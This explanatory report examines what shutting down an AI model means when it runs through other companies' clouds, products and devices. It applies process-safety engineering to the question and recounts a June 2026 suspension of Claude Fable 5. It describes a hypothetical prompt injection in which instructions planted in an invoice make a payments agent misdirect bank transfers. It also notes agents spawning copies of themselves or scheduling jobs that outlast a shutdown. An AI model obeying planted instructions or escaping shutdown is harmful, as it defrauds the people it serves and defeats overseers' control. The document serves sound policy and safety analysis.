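# Shutdown requirements for AI models embedded in other companies' products

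## What does shutting down a model mean when it runs inside another company's product?

Shutting down an AI model means stopping it from producing answers, for one user or for everyone. A company that trains a model, runs it on its own computers and sells it only through its own app can do that alone. But many models now run inside other companies' coding assistants, web browsers and office software, on computers that may belong to the company that trained the model, a cloud provider or the customer.

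US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. A developer's obligations under the bill would depend on where the copies of its model are located and which of several different actions counts as a shutdown.

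### Some vocabulary

A model is a program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or an instruction to another program. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. Running it to get answers is called inference. The model computes an output from the input and the weights each time it receives a request, and does nothing between requests.

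An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to a model and get answers back. The person using the software may never learn that a model is involved. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to carry out real-world tasks. In practice, an agent is software that calls a model repeatedly, passes its outputs to tools such as a mailbox or a payment system, and feeds the results back to the model.

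The developer is the company that trained the model. A deployer builds the model into its own product or operations, as GitHub does with Anthropic's Claude models in its coding assistant, Copilot. The host runs the computers used for inference, and can be the developer, a cloud company or the deployer.

### How a model reaches a product

The simplest case is a product that uses the model through the developer's own API. The deployer's software sends every request to machines that the developer operates, and the weights stay on those machines. If the developer refuses the requests, every product that depends on them stops getting answers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a slow version of this, in which the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. After retirement, requests to that model return a "not found" error.

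Many deployers buy through a cloud company instead, because they already have a contract, a billing account and security controls there. The company that runs the marketplace may not be the one hosting the model. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, published by Anthropic, describes Claude in Microsoft's Azure marketplace as a service that Anthropic operates, on Azure machines for some models and on its own infrastructure for the rest. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the inference. Microsoft itself hosts the OpenAI models in the same marketplace, and they do not interact with any service that OpenAI runs. If OpenAI blocked every request to its own API, the Azure copies would keep running until Microsoft stopped them.

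Amazon's cloud, AWS, sells Claude through two offerings. It lists Anthropic as the operator of Claude Platform on AWS and itself as the operator of Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure on Bedrock. AWS's machines run the inference, so they must hold a working copy of the weights, but the guide doesn't describe how AWS stores it. Google Cloud likewise offers a "Google managed" and an "Anthropic managed" Claude.

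Switching off one version of Claude on all of these services therefore requires action by three companies, which already retire models on different schedules. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026, and Opus 4.1 on August 5, on the platforms it operates. Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, a guide recent enough to cover Claude Fable 5.2, still lists all three older models as "deprecated", which in Anthropic's terminology means that they still work. These were routine retirements, so the difference in dates is not evidence that Google would act slowly in an emergency. But a developer can truthfully announce a model's retirement while customers can still use it elsewhere.

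Contracts may also provide a way to have a model shut down. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI while it is running, reports that a Google Cloud safety addendum contains consent and revocation procedures for designated models, including Claude Fable. Anyone with a contractual right to have a model stopped still relies on someone else to stop it and to report that they have.

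Anthropic would have difficulty confirming that a model had been shut down on Bedrock, because usage logs go to AWS's monitoring tools. Anthropic could send a test request, like any other customer, and check that it fails. But the Bedrock guide lists 27 AWS regions, and one failed request is weak evidence about all of them. Keeping the developer separate from customers' usage is deliberate, and it is part of what customers pay for. AWS recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to run the inference and to be the only company processing their data. A law that let the developer shut down models on Bedrock and monitor their usage directly would take away some of the separation those customers chose.

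Customers have some control of their own. Administrators can use access policies to block a model on Bedrock for their whole organisation. AWS no longer requires them to enable each model first, so they now have to make a deliberate decision to block one. They also have to know that the model is there. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, says that larger companies do not always know when a vendor turns on AI functions in software they already use. Some of these companies now ask for stop clauses in their contracts, because they can no longer shut the system down by switching off a machine in their own building.

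Some customers still have the machine in their own building, where the developer may not be able to shut the model down directly. Google sells a version of its cloud for isolated ("air-gapped") networks. It needs no connection to Google, and staff download the software elsewhere and carry it in on an external hard drive or thumb drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google's Gemini models can run there too, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). Google would have to send a shutdown order by phone or thumb drive, and the customer would have to carry it out. In 2026, the dispute over Claude in Pentagon networks raised the public question of whether a developer can reach copies of its model inside a customer's network.

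Fine-tuning adds another kind of copy. A customer trains an existing model further on its own data, producing a derivative with altered weights. On Azure, a fine-tuned OpenAI model is available only to the customer that made it, and that customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft can also throttle or suspend the customer's account if it detects abuse. OpenAI has no part in either. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown as covering the model's training, the model itself and all derivatives "controlled by the developer". That definition arguably would not have covered a customer's fine-tuned copy on Azure.

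Small models can run on a user's own device. Google's Chrome browser downloads one, Gemini Nano, the first time a website requests it. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, so a laptop that stays shut keeps the old one. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser can also delete the model at any moment, even in the middle of a prompt. It does so when disk space runs low, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the user has not met other eligibility conditions for 30 days. A later request from a website can trigger a new download. The user can look up the installed version on an internal browser page, but websites that use the model cannot check the version in code. Google's document describes updates and routine deletion but no emergency recall.

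The last case is open weights, which anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall such a model after its release. Users can also strip its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. Even a single company can lose track of its own copies. AWS describes four ways to run the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, or smaller models derived from it, on its cloud, and the standalone model works independently of DeepSeek's own systems. AWS recommends an organisation-wide block, which covers copies that staff deploy through two AWS managed services but not copies that they import themselves or run directly on rented machines.

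The table sets the routes side by side. A party "holds the weights" if a copy that can run sits on its machines.

| Route | Host | Who holds the weights | Who can stop it | Who can see that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; customers see requests fail |
| Cloud marketplace, developer-operated (Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud) | Developer, in some cases on the cloud company's machines | Developer; also the cloud company, where the model runs on its machines | Developer | Developer; customers for their own use |
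| Cloud marketplace, cloud-operated (Claude on Bedrock, Google-managed Claude, OpenAI models on Azure) | Cloud company | Cloud company and developer | Cloud company; customers for their own use; the developer only by asking | Cloud company; customers for their own use |
| Isolated network (Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud) | Customer | Customer and developer | Customer | Customer |
| Fine-tuned derivative (OpenAI models on Azure) | Microsoft | Microsoft, for one customer's exclusive use | Customer, by deleting it; Microsoft, by suspending the account | Microsoft and the customer |
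| Copy on a device (Gemini Nano in Chrome) | The device's owner | Every device with the model, and Google | Chrome's automatic deletion; an employer, by policy; Google, by an update once the browser starts | The user of each device |
| Open weights (DeepSeek-R1) | Anyone | Everyone who has downloaded them | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy |

### Five things people call shutdown

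The smallest kind of shutdown is ending a session, which stops one conversation or one run of an agent. The user, or the program that launched the agent, can start another a second later.

Suspending an account stops every session under one customer's name without affecting other customers. The effect is narrow if the customer is one person, but if the customer is a deployer with a million users, all of them lose access to the model through the deployer's product. If only one of those users is dangerous, the developer may have no way to cut off only that user, who may not have an account with the developer.

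A third act is to stop running one version of a model for all users, which is roughly what people mean by a "kill switch". In June 2026, for instance, GitHub (2026) suspended Claude Fable 5 throughout Copilot while the other Claude models there remained available. Stopping a version across all routes requires every host to act, and if the weights are open, nobody knows how many hosts there are or who they all are.

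Withdrawing a model's weights goes further than stopping inference, since it removes the means of starting the model again. Developers normally keep the weights when they retire a model, so they could run it again. Anthropic had committed to preserving its models' weights before it retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, as explained in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. There are decent reasons to keep weights, including research access. Withdrawal is also much harder to confirm than a stop to inference. A failed request is at least some evidence that inference has stopped, but no equivalent test can show whether a spare copy of the weights exists on a disk somewhere.

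The last meaning of shutdown is halting what an agent has already started. An agent can schedule jobs, obtain passwords and access tokens, start other programs, and launch more copies of itself. Only some of these end when the model is shut down. A second session of the same model, under a different account, keeps running if the first account is suspended but stops if the whole version is shut down. A copy on another host keeps running if only the developer carries out the shutdown. A scheduled job that makes no calls to the model keeps running in all of these cases.

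*Beyond Training* defines an off switch as four documented procedures: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring a version and, under catastrophic conditions, terminating the platform. These are sensible requirements for a platform, but they act only on the platform's own service. A company could have all four working and still leave model weights on other people's machines and an agent's tasks unfinished.

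### The agent that has queued payments

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI agent to pay suppliers. At 5 p.m. the agent processes the day's invoices and queues forty transfers with the bank for 6 a.m. the next day. A fraudster has planted instructions in one invoice that cause the agent to direct a dozen of the transfers to the fraudster's account. At 8 p.m. the model's developer notices that this version of the model is following such instructions worldwide, and stops all inference within a minute. The developer has shut down the model in the usual sense, but the bank will still send the queued transfers at 6 a.m. unless someone cancels them.

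At six the bank still pays the fraudster, because the transfers are entries in its system and it can execute them without the model. If the agent was due to compare the queue with the supplier register at half past five and cancel any mismatches, the shutdown has made things worse by removing a check that might have caught the fraud.

Some products address part of this problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Blocking credentials would keep the agent from queuing a forty-first payment but would not by itself recall the forty that the bank has already accepted.

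To end the danger by six, someone has to cancel or hold the transfers, revoke the agent's access to the bank, and check what else it has scheduled. Engineers would call the result a safe state. The developer cannot do this because it has no login at the bank and probably does not know the payments exist. A cloud company hosting the model cannot do it either. The deployer can, if someone tells it during the evening that the model has been stopped and why, and if an employee with authority over the bank account is still awake.

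## How do process-safety engineers specify a shutdown?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that keeps a plant safe when something else goes wrong, such as a valve that closes by itself before a tank overflows. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, IEC 61508, and a version for the process industries, IEC 61511, which covers chemicals, oil and gas, paper and non-nuclear power generation. In its *Discipline guidance*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects sites that could have a major accident to show that they meet IEC 61511 or an equivalent. India adopted the 2003 edition of IEC 61511's first part unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published it as *Functional safety* (2009). The IEC has since replaced that edition but kept the same bands of required reliability.

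Under these standards, a safety function reaches or holds a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event, so engineers have to work out what could go wrong before they can specify a shutdown. They also have to ask whether they need the function at all. Under IEC 61511, the preferred option is a process that is safe by design, with protective systems used only for the risk that remains.

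### Closing a valve before a tank overflows

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. About 300 tonnes escaped and vapour spread as far as 250 metres before the cloud exploded. In 2009 the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group published guidance for similar sites, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which includes a worked example of how the parts of a shutdown work together.

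The tank in the example is 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres. Fuel flows in at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by up to four centimetres a minute.

A sensor measures the fuel level in the tank. It should be physically and electrically separate from the gauge that staff use for routine filling, since a stuck gauge may be the reason the tank is overfilling. A logic solver, which can be a relay or a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a preset level called the trip point. When the fuel reaches that level, the logic solver signals the final element, the part that physically acts, which here is a valve on the filling line.

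For a fuel tank, the safe state is that no more fuel is entering. Signalling the valve to close is not enough, and neither is closing it if it still leaks. The system must normally stay in the safe state until someone resets it. Some processes are safe only while something keeps controlling them, so switching everything off would be dangerous. Even on a fuel tank, closing the valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline, so some sites have to stop the flow gradually.

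The example allows two minutes between the trip and the end of the flow, including time for an operator to close another valve from the control room if the automatic trip fails. In that time, 40 cubic metres of fuel arrive and the level rises eight centimetres. The engineers therefore set the trip point at 19.92 metres, or lower if they need to allow for surges and for fuel that expands as it warms.

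Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous condition and the resulting harm, if nothing intervenes. Suppose the tank should have stopped filling at 19 metres but didn't, and will overflow 25 minutes later. With the trip point at 19.92 metres, the shutdown starts after 23 minutes, which is acceptable only because two minutes is enough to stop the flow. If stopping the flow took ten minutes, perhaps because someone had to walk to the valve, the engineers would have to lower the trip point to 19.6 metres and give up some storage space.

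### What goes into the specification

Engineers record all of this in a safety requirements specification, and design the shutdown system to match it. The 2003 text of IEC 61511 lists 27 items, which cover:

- each safety function, its safe state, and the expected causes and frequency of demands
- the measurements and trip points, the logic that connects inputs to outputs, and the output actions, with criteria for their success (for example, that a valve shuts tightly)
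- the response time
- the safety integrity level (SIL) and mode of operation, the interval between proof tests, a feasible repair time, and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips
- common-cause failures, dangerous combinations of outputs, and states that are safe individually but hazardous together
- manual shutdown, resetting and restarting, and any overrides or bypasses, including how staff clear them
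- how the shutdown system can itself fail, what should happen when it does, and whether it acts by applying power or by cutting it
- the software requirements, and the interfaces with operators and other systems
- the plant's normal and abnormal operating modes, including maintenance, and the safety functions each one needs
- the environmental extremes that the equipment will meet, and anything that must keep working during a major accident, such as a valve in a fire

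Some of these would be easy to leave out. For example, venting gas to a flare may be safe for any one unit in a plant, but not for several at once. A similar problem could arise if thousands of products lost the same AI model and all sent their requests to the same substitute.

HSE also requires a site's safety report to list every safety function, show a direct link between the shutdown system and the hazard, and explain how the site arrived at its test frequency. If a shutdown system is the only means of reducing a risk, inspectors should examine it in detail.

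### How reliable does the shutdown have to be?

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the shutdown function. If a shutdown valve seizes, the fault has no effect until the tank it protects next overfills, which may be years later. Engineers call this low-demand operation and measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Demands that come more than once a year usually count as high demand, and engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. A demand will soon follow a failure, so accidents can happen about as often as the function fails. The hourly rate also applies to continuous operation, where the function controls the process all the time and its failure creates a hazard even if nothing else goes wrong.

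| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

SIL 4 is rare in the process industry. Under IEC 61511, engineers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. They should instead consider changing the process or adding other safeguards.

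Suppose that without a shutdown a tank would overflow once every five years, and that the owner and the regulator will tolerate an overflow once in 1,000 years. Then:

maximum PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ demand frequency = 0.001 per year ÷ 0.2 per year = 0.005

The shutdown may fail at most once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Specifying only "SIL 2" would be too loose, because a shutdown that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands is also SIL 2 and would let the tank overflow about once in 560 years.

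If demands came every month, the same division would give a PFD of about 0.00008, or SIL 4. That calculation is wrong for a valve that breaks and stays broken, because the valve can cause only one overflow before somebody finds out. The owner needs it to fail dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, so SIL 2 is still enough. Dividing by the number of demands is right for a shutdown that depends on someone answering the phone, because it can fail again each month.

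Both inputs to the division need evidence. To estimate a demand rate, the Process Safety Leadership Group multiplies how often staff do a task by the chance that they get it wrong. A weekly task with a 1% chance of error produces 0.52 errors a year. If an alarm prompts an operator to catch nine in ten of those errors, the demand rate on the automatic shutdown is about once every 19 years.

The guidance gives an ordinary alarm no more credit than that. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in the time available. They may also hesitate if a shutdown could lead to criticism later. The group also supports an industry recommendation against claiming SIL 2 or higher for any safety function that includes an operator's response. So a shutdown that waits for a human decision could not meet the target of one failure in 200 demands.

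The tolerable frequency of an accident depends on the harm it could do. In the guidance's table, which is based on HSE's criteria, an accident that could kill 11 to 50 people is "broadly acceptable" only if it happens less than once in ten million years. If it happens more often than that, but no more than once in 10,000 years, the site may operate but must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An overflow every 1,000 years could still meet these limits if few overflows lead to an explosion, so the analysts would also have to estimate how many do.

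### Finding the same parts around an embedded model

The accounts-department agent that a fraudster tricked into queuing transfers has an equivalent for each part of the tank's shutdown.

| Part | Fuel tank | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Fuel overflows | The bank pays the fraudster |
| Demand | Filling does not stop when it should | The agent follows instructions planted in an invoice |
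| Sensor | Level sensor | The developer's monitoring; the deployer's check of payees against its supplier register |
| Logic solver | Relay or dedicated computer | Staff at the developer or the deployer, or an automatic rule |
| Final element | Valve on the filling line | The host's block on inference, the deployer's removal of the agent's bank access, and the bank's cancellation of queued transfers |
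| Safe state | No more fuel enters | No fraudulent transfer can go out, and the agent can queue no more |
| Process safety time | 25 minutes | 13 hours, from 5 p.m. to 6 a.m. |

The standard defines a final element as the component that carries out the action necessary to reach the safe state. The tank has one, but the agent needs three because blocking inference does only part of what is necessary to reach its safe state. No single company operates all three.

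Other products leave much less time than these 13 hours. If the agent could make instant payments, the process safety time might be a few seconds. A shutdown that relied on a person noticing something odd would be too late, so the deployer would need an automatic check before each payment.

The logic solver is hard to fit to an AI model. If a person or a committee decides when to stop the model, the whole function would be SIL 1 at best under the fuel-storage guidance. An automatic rule could in principle do better, but it could also switch off a product with a million users by mistake. A specification would therefore need a limit on spurious trips as well as a PFD.

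IEC 61511 leaves the division of duties between companies to safety planning and national regulations. After Buncefield, the official investigation recommended that the site receiving the fuel have ultimate control of tank filling and be able to stop or divert a delivery safely without relying on a remote third party or on communications with a remote location. The equivalent for an embedded model is that the deployer can stop its own use of the model, and whatever the model has set in motion, even when the deployer can't reach the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act puts the duty on the developer, which is more like the company sending the fuel. There is a case for having both companies able to shut the model down, since a developer may spot a pattern across thousands of customers that none of them could see alone.

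None of this requires AI inside the shutdown function. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), treats AI that performs a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The difference matters because AI components are hard to justify by the usual route. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) points out that developers build them with methods very unlike those that conventional safety standards recommend. Anyone who uses such a component for safety needs other arguments to show that it is good enough. Programs that reject requests to a model or revoke a password can be ordinary software. But if the sensor is a second AI model that looks for dangerous outputs, it needs those other arguments, even if the final element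 is very reliable.

### Hazards and demands that nobody has counted

The comparison is weakest at the beginning, where engineers identify the hazards. Two specialists in critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. describe the environment
2. state what the system must do
3. analyse the hazards
4. write the safety requirements
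5. check that those requirements deal with every hazard
6. specify how the system will work
7. build it and verify that it meets the specification
8. assemble the whole argument that it is safe

The first five steps are difficult for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building the applications have to do those steps. Similarly, the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aeroplane. Likewise, "shut down the model" is not a complete safety function until someone names the product and the harm. The developer can still give deployers something to build on, such as a promise that a version of the model will stop running on the developer's own servers within a stated time.

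Mistakes in these early steps can lead to accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify that the system met its requirements. They attribute the failures to step 5, and often to earlier steps. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They write from long experience but give no tally of accidents, and aircraft software differs from a shutdown order that crosses several companies. But if the pattern carries over, a shutdown that works exactly as specified could still leave the queued payments untouched, because the specification omitted them.

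Demand rates are also mostly guesswork. A developer learns little from a year in which its model never needed an emergency shutdown, because even if such emergencies averaged three a year, about one year in twenty would have none. The developer may well replace the model before it has a second year of data. With the same tolerable harm rate of once in 1,000 years, a demand every 50 years requires a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1, while a demand every year requires 0.001, at the strictest end of SIL 2. IEC 61511's partial remedy is to start with an assumed rate and compare it with the actual rate during operation. Developers and deployers could do this too if they recorded every time they needed to stop a model, including the times they failed to.

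There is also no agreed table of tolerable harm for AI like the one for fuel depots. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question, and warn that minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale. If 10,000 deployers each tolerated one serious harm every 1,000 years, there would be ten a year in total. A fault in their shared model could also cause many of those harms on the same day. The fuel-storage guidance addresses a smaller version of this problem by suggesting that a site with ten or more tanks may need a separate assessment of their combined risk.

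Malicious users make an average PFD even less reliable. The average is only useful if demands don't tend to arrive when the shutdown is most likely to fail, and a fraudster can choose to send an invoice on the evening before a public holiday. The third edition of IEC 61508, described in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), requires engineers to consider security in the hazard and risk analysis. It sets no other requirements of its own for malevolent action and refers to separate security standards.

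### Worn parts and faulty instructions

Hardware wears out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will seize, but a company with records on many valves can estimate how often valves seize. The standards call these random failures, and the PFD formulas handle them better than any other kind of failure.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, the design, the software or the way people operate the system, and it goes away only when someone changes that cause. If a cloud company's shutdown script leaves out one data-centre region, the script and every copy of it will miss that region every time. Replacing the computer won't fix this, and records of how often computers break can't be used to estimate the chance that an engineer left out a line. Almost everything that could go wrong with a block on inference is a systematic failure, including expired passwords, out-of-date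 lists of servers, and contracts that give the wrong person authority to act.

The standards treat systematic failures as usually impossible to quantify, so they regulate how people do the work. Engineers must follow a planned life cycle from specification to decommissioning, track every version of every component, and control changes. Before the hazard is present, a team that includes at least one senior person from outside the design project must assess the system. For software, IEC 61508 grades the required techniques by "systematic capability", according to a draft with the same title that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment. A claim of SIL 2 therefore combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with working practices for everything else. Those practices are a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but they don't show that software fails less than once in 200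 demands.

These rules are only starting to cover AI. The third edition of IEC 61508 clarifies how far it applies to AI, and distinguishes the SIL a function requires from the systematic capability its makers have achieved. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition remains in force until then.

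Bloomfield and Rushby are fairly reassuring about ordinary software. Aviation relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but which the industry knows how to do. The same methods would suit a program that blocks requests or cancels transfers. They work much less well on a model that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody understands in detail how it produces its answers. Such a model can only be tested from outside, for instance with random inputs or deliberate attacks, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives very low confidence.

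Process-safety engineers suggest adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour as it runs and that engineers can examine thoroughly. A nuclear reactor's protection system is similar, needing only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed picture of the core. For the payments agent, the guard could be a short program that holds any transfer whose account number differs from the one in the supplier register, without having to recognise a planted instruction. A guard that stopped a model from helping someone make a weapon would be much harder to write, because there is no register of harmless questions to check against.

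## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was switched off worldwide in June 2026?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody that evening. The models ran on Anthropic's own service, on three clouds and inside other companies' products, so the order was a test of shutting off access through several routes at once.

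Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of organisations that work on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5's safeguards would send requests on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

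### How long each route took to stop

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 8:50 p.m. Eastern, the company posted a notice on its status page. IsDown, a company that collects such notices, preserved a copy with its posting time in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

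Some customers still had access at that point, including Simon Willison, a software developer. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that Fable 5 was still working at 9:01 p.m. in Claude's web app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He also ran a script that sent "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API about once a minute. It got a reply just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59, so his access ended 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order.

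It also came 69 minutes after the notice headed "We've suspended access". The delay may be innocent, since withdrawing a model from a large service may take a while. But a regulator who accepted the notice as proof of a completed shutdown would have been wrong for more than an hour.

AWS posted its own notice at 9:26 p.m., which IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The notice doesn't give the time when AWS finished. Pingoru (2026), another collector of status notices, preserved an update from the afternoon of June 15 confirming that both models were unavailable in every region. The copies on Bedrock probably stopped on the first evening, but the two notices confirm only that they were off by the third day.

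Less evidence is available for the other routes. On July 1 GitHub announced that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot, but the post, as copied by the news aggregator traeai (2026), doesn't give the date or time when the model stopped. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's launch on June 9 but not its suspension or return. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) describes Microsoft's marketplace during the suspension but doesn't give a stop time. Anthropic operates Claude there, so it presumably did not have to wait for Microsoft.

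| Route | Who had to act | Best public time for the stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | 9:59 p.m. on June 12 | One customer's requests, about a minute apart |
| Claude's web app and Claude Code | Anthropic | After 9:01 p.m. on June 12 | The same customer, who still had access then |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Off by June 15, probably on June 12 | Two AWS notices |
| Google Cloud | Google, for the copies it manages | None | No entry in the release notes |
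| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | None | No time in the press coverage |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | None | GitHub's July 1 post on the model's return, with no stop time |

A few hours is quick for a stop across several companies, which suggests that hosted copies are not hard to stop when the developer cooperates and the hosts comply. The same response would have been in time for the payments agent, with its 13 hours, but far too late for an agent that makes instant payments. Anthropic's statements do not separate the time it spent deciding from the time its engineers spent carrying out the stop, and a specification would need both.

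None of these companies published a stopped share either, meaning the fraction of running copies that had stopped by a given time. The closest thing to one was AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a monitoring page that listed the model as offline since June 12. It tested the model every five minutes through Anthropic's API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Because it tested only those two routes, it would have missed a copy still answering requests in a neglected cloud region.

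### Running sessions and other companies' products

Accounts differ slightly on what happened to people who were mid-task. The blog post *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing* cites BleepingComputer's report that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, while new ones started on the account's default model or on Opus 4.8. Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter, describes new sessions the same way and adds that API calls returned errors. The error message Willison received included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, but the script still had to make the change.

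The blogger's own session, however, kept running. Claude Code displayed a banner saying that Fable 5 was unavailable and that it was falling back to Opus 4.8. The post places this on Friday afternoon, hours before Willison lost access. The blogger may have misremembered the time, Anthropic may have cut some users off early, or the fallback may have had another cause.

Products built on the model also behaved differently from one another:

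- GitLab, which hosts software projects, still offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant after the model had gone. Everyone who chose it got an error. As GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records, engineers fixed the resulting error rates by removing the model from the product, and users had to pick another by hand.
- At Netlify, a web-hosting company, requests to Fable 5 were failing too. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) puts the company's notice at 4:25 a.m. on June 13, eleven hours after the order.
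- Cosmic, a content-management company, moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* claims that it did so "the moment the directive landed" and with no downtime. The first part can't be quite literal, since the letter went to Anthropic.

All of these relied on Opus 4.8 or some other model staying up. At 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's access ended, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, according to the log kept by IsDown (2026). A rush of displaced requests would explain the errors. Process engineers look for this kind of knock-on failure when several units shut down together. But the log also records further problems with Opus 4.8 on June 15 and 16, so the timing may be a coincidence.

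This was an easy test in several ways. Customers had had only three days to build anything that depended on Fable 5. GitHub had announced a gradual rollout and left the model off by default for business customers. The replacement came from the same company and worked through the same API. No host is known to have refused the request, and no agent to have tried to keep itself running. An order to stop every Claude model, or one that had been in use for a year, would have caused much more disruption and given people more reason to try to get around it.

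The notices also cover only requests to the model, not anything its agents had already started. AWS (2026) had advertised that Fable 5 could work for extended periods without intervention, so some customers presumably had long jobs running that Friday evening.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

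A developer's systems record accounts, passwords, billing addresses and regions rather than users' nationalities. Blocking all traffic from abroad would have cut off travelling Americans and missed foreign nationals living in the United States. Serving only American companies would not have complied either, because they employ foreigners. And when a model runs inside another company's product, its developer may see only that company's account. On Friday evening, only switching the model off for everyone was sure to satisfy the order.

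A narrower arrangement became possible on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5's return for a set of US organisations. But Mythos 5 had always had few customers, and by then the government and the company had been talking for two weeks. Neither was true of Fable 5 when it was switched off. By Anthropic's description, it had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The shutdown was all or nothing, but a requirement could include narrower options, such as stopping the model for a particular customer, country or product. These would help only if the shutdown order used categories that the developer can identify. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would make a narrower shutdown possible,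 but would mean collecting passport details from people using the model for everyday tasks.

The broad shutdown also took the models away from people defending computer systems. Alex Stamos and other security leaders complained about this in an open letter quoted by the law firm Steptoe, saying they saw no "real risk to justify it".

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

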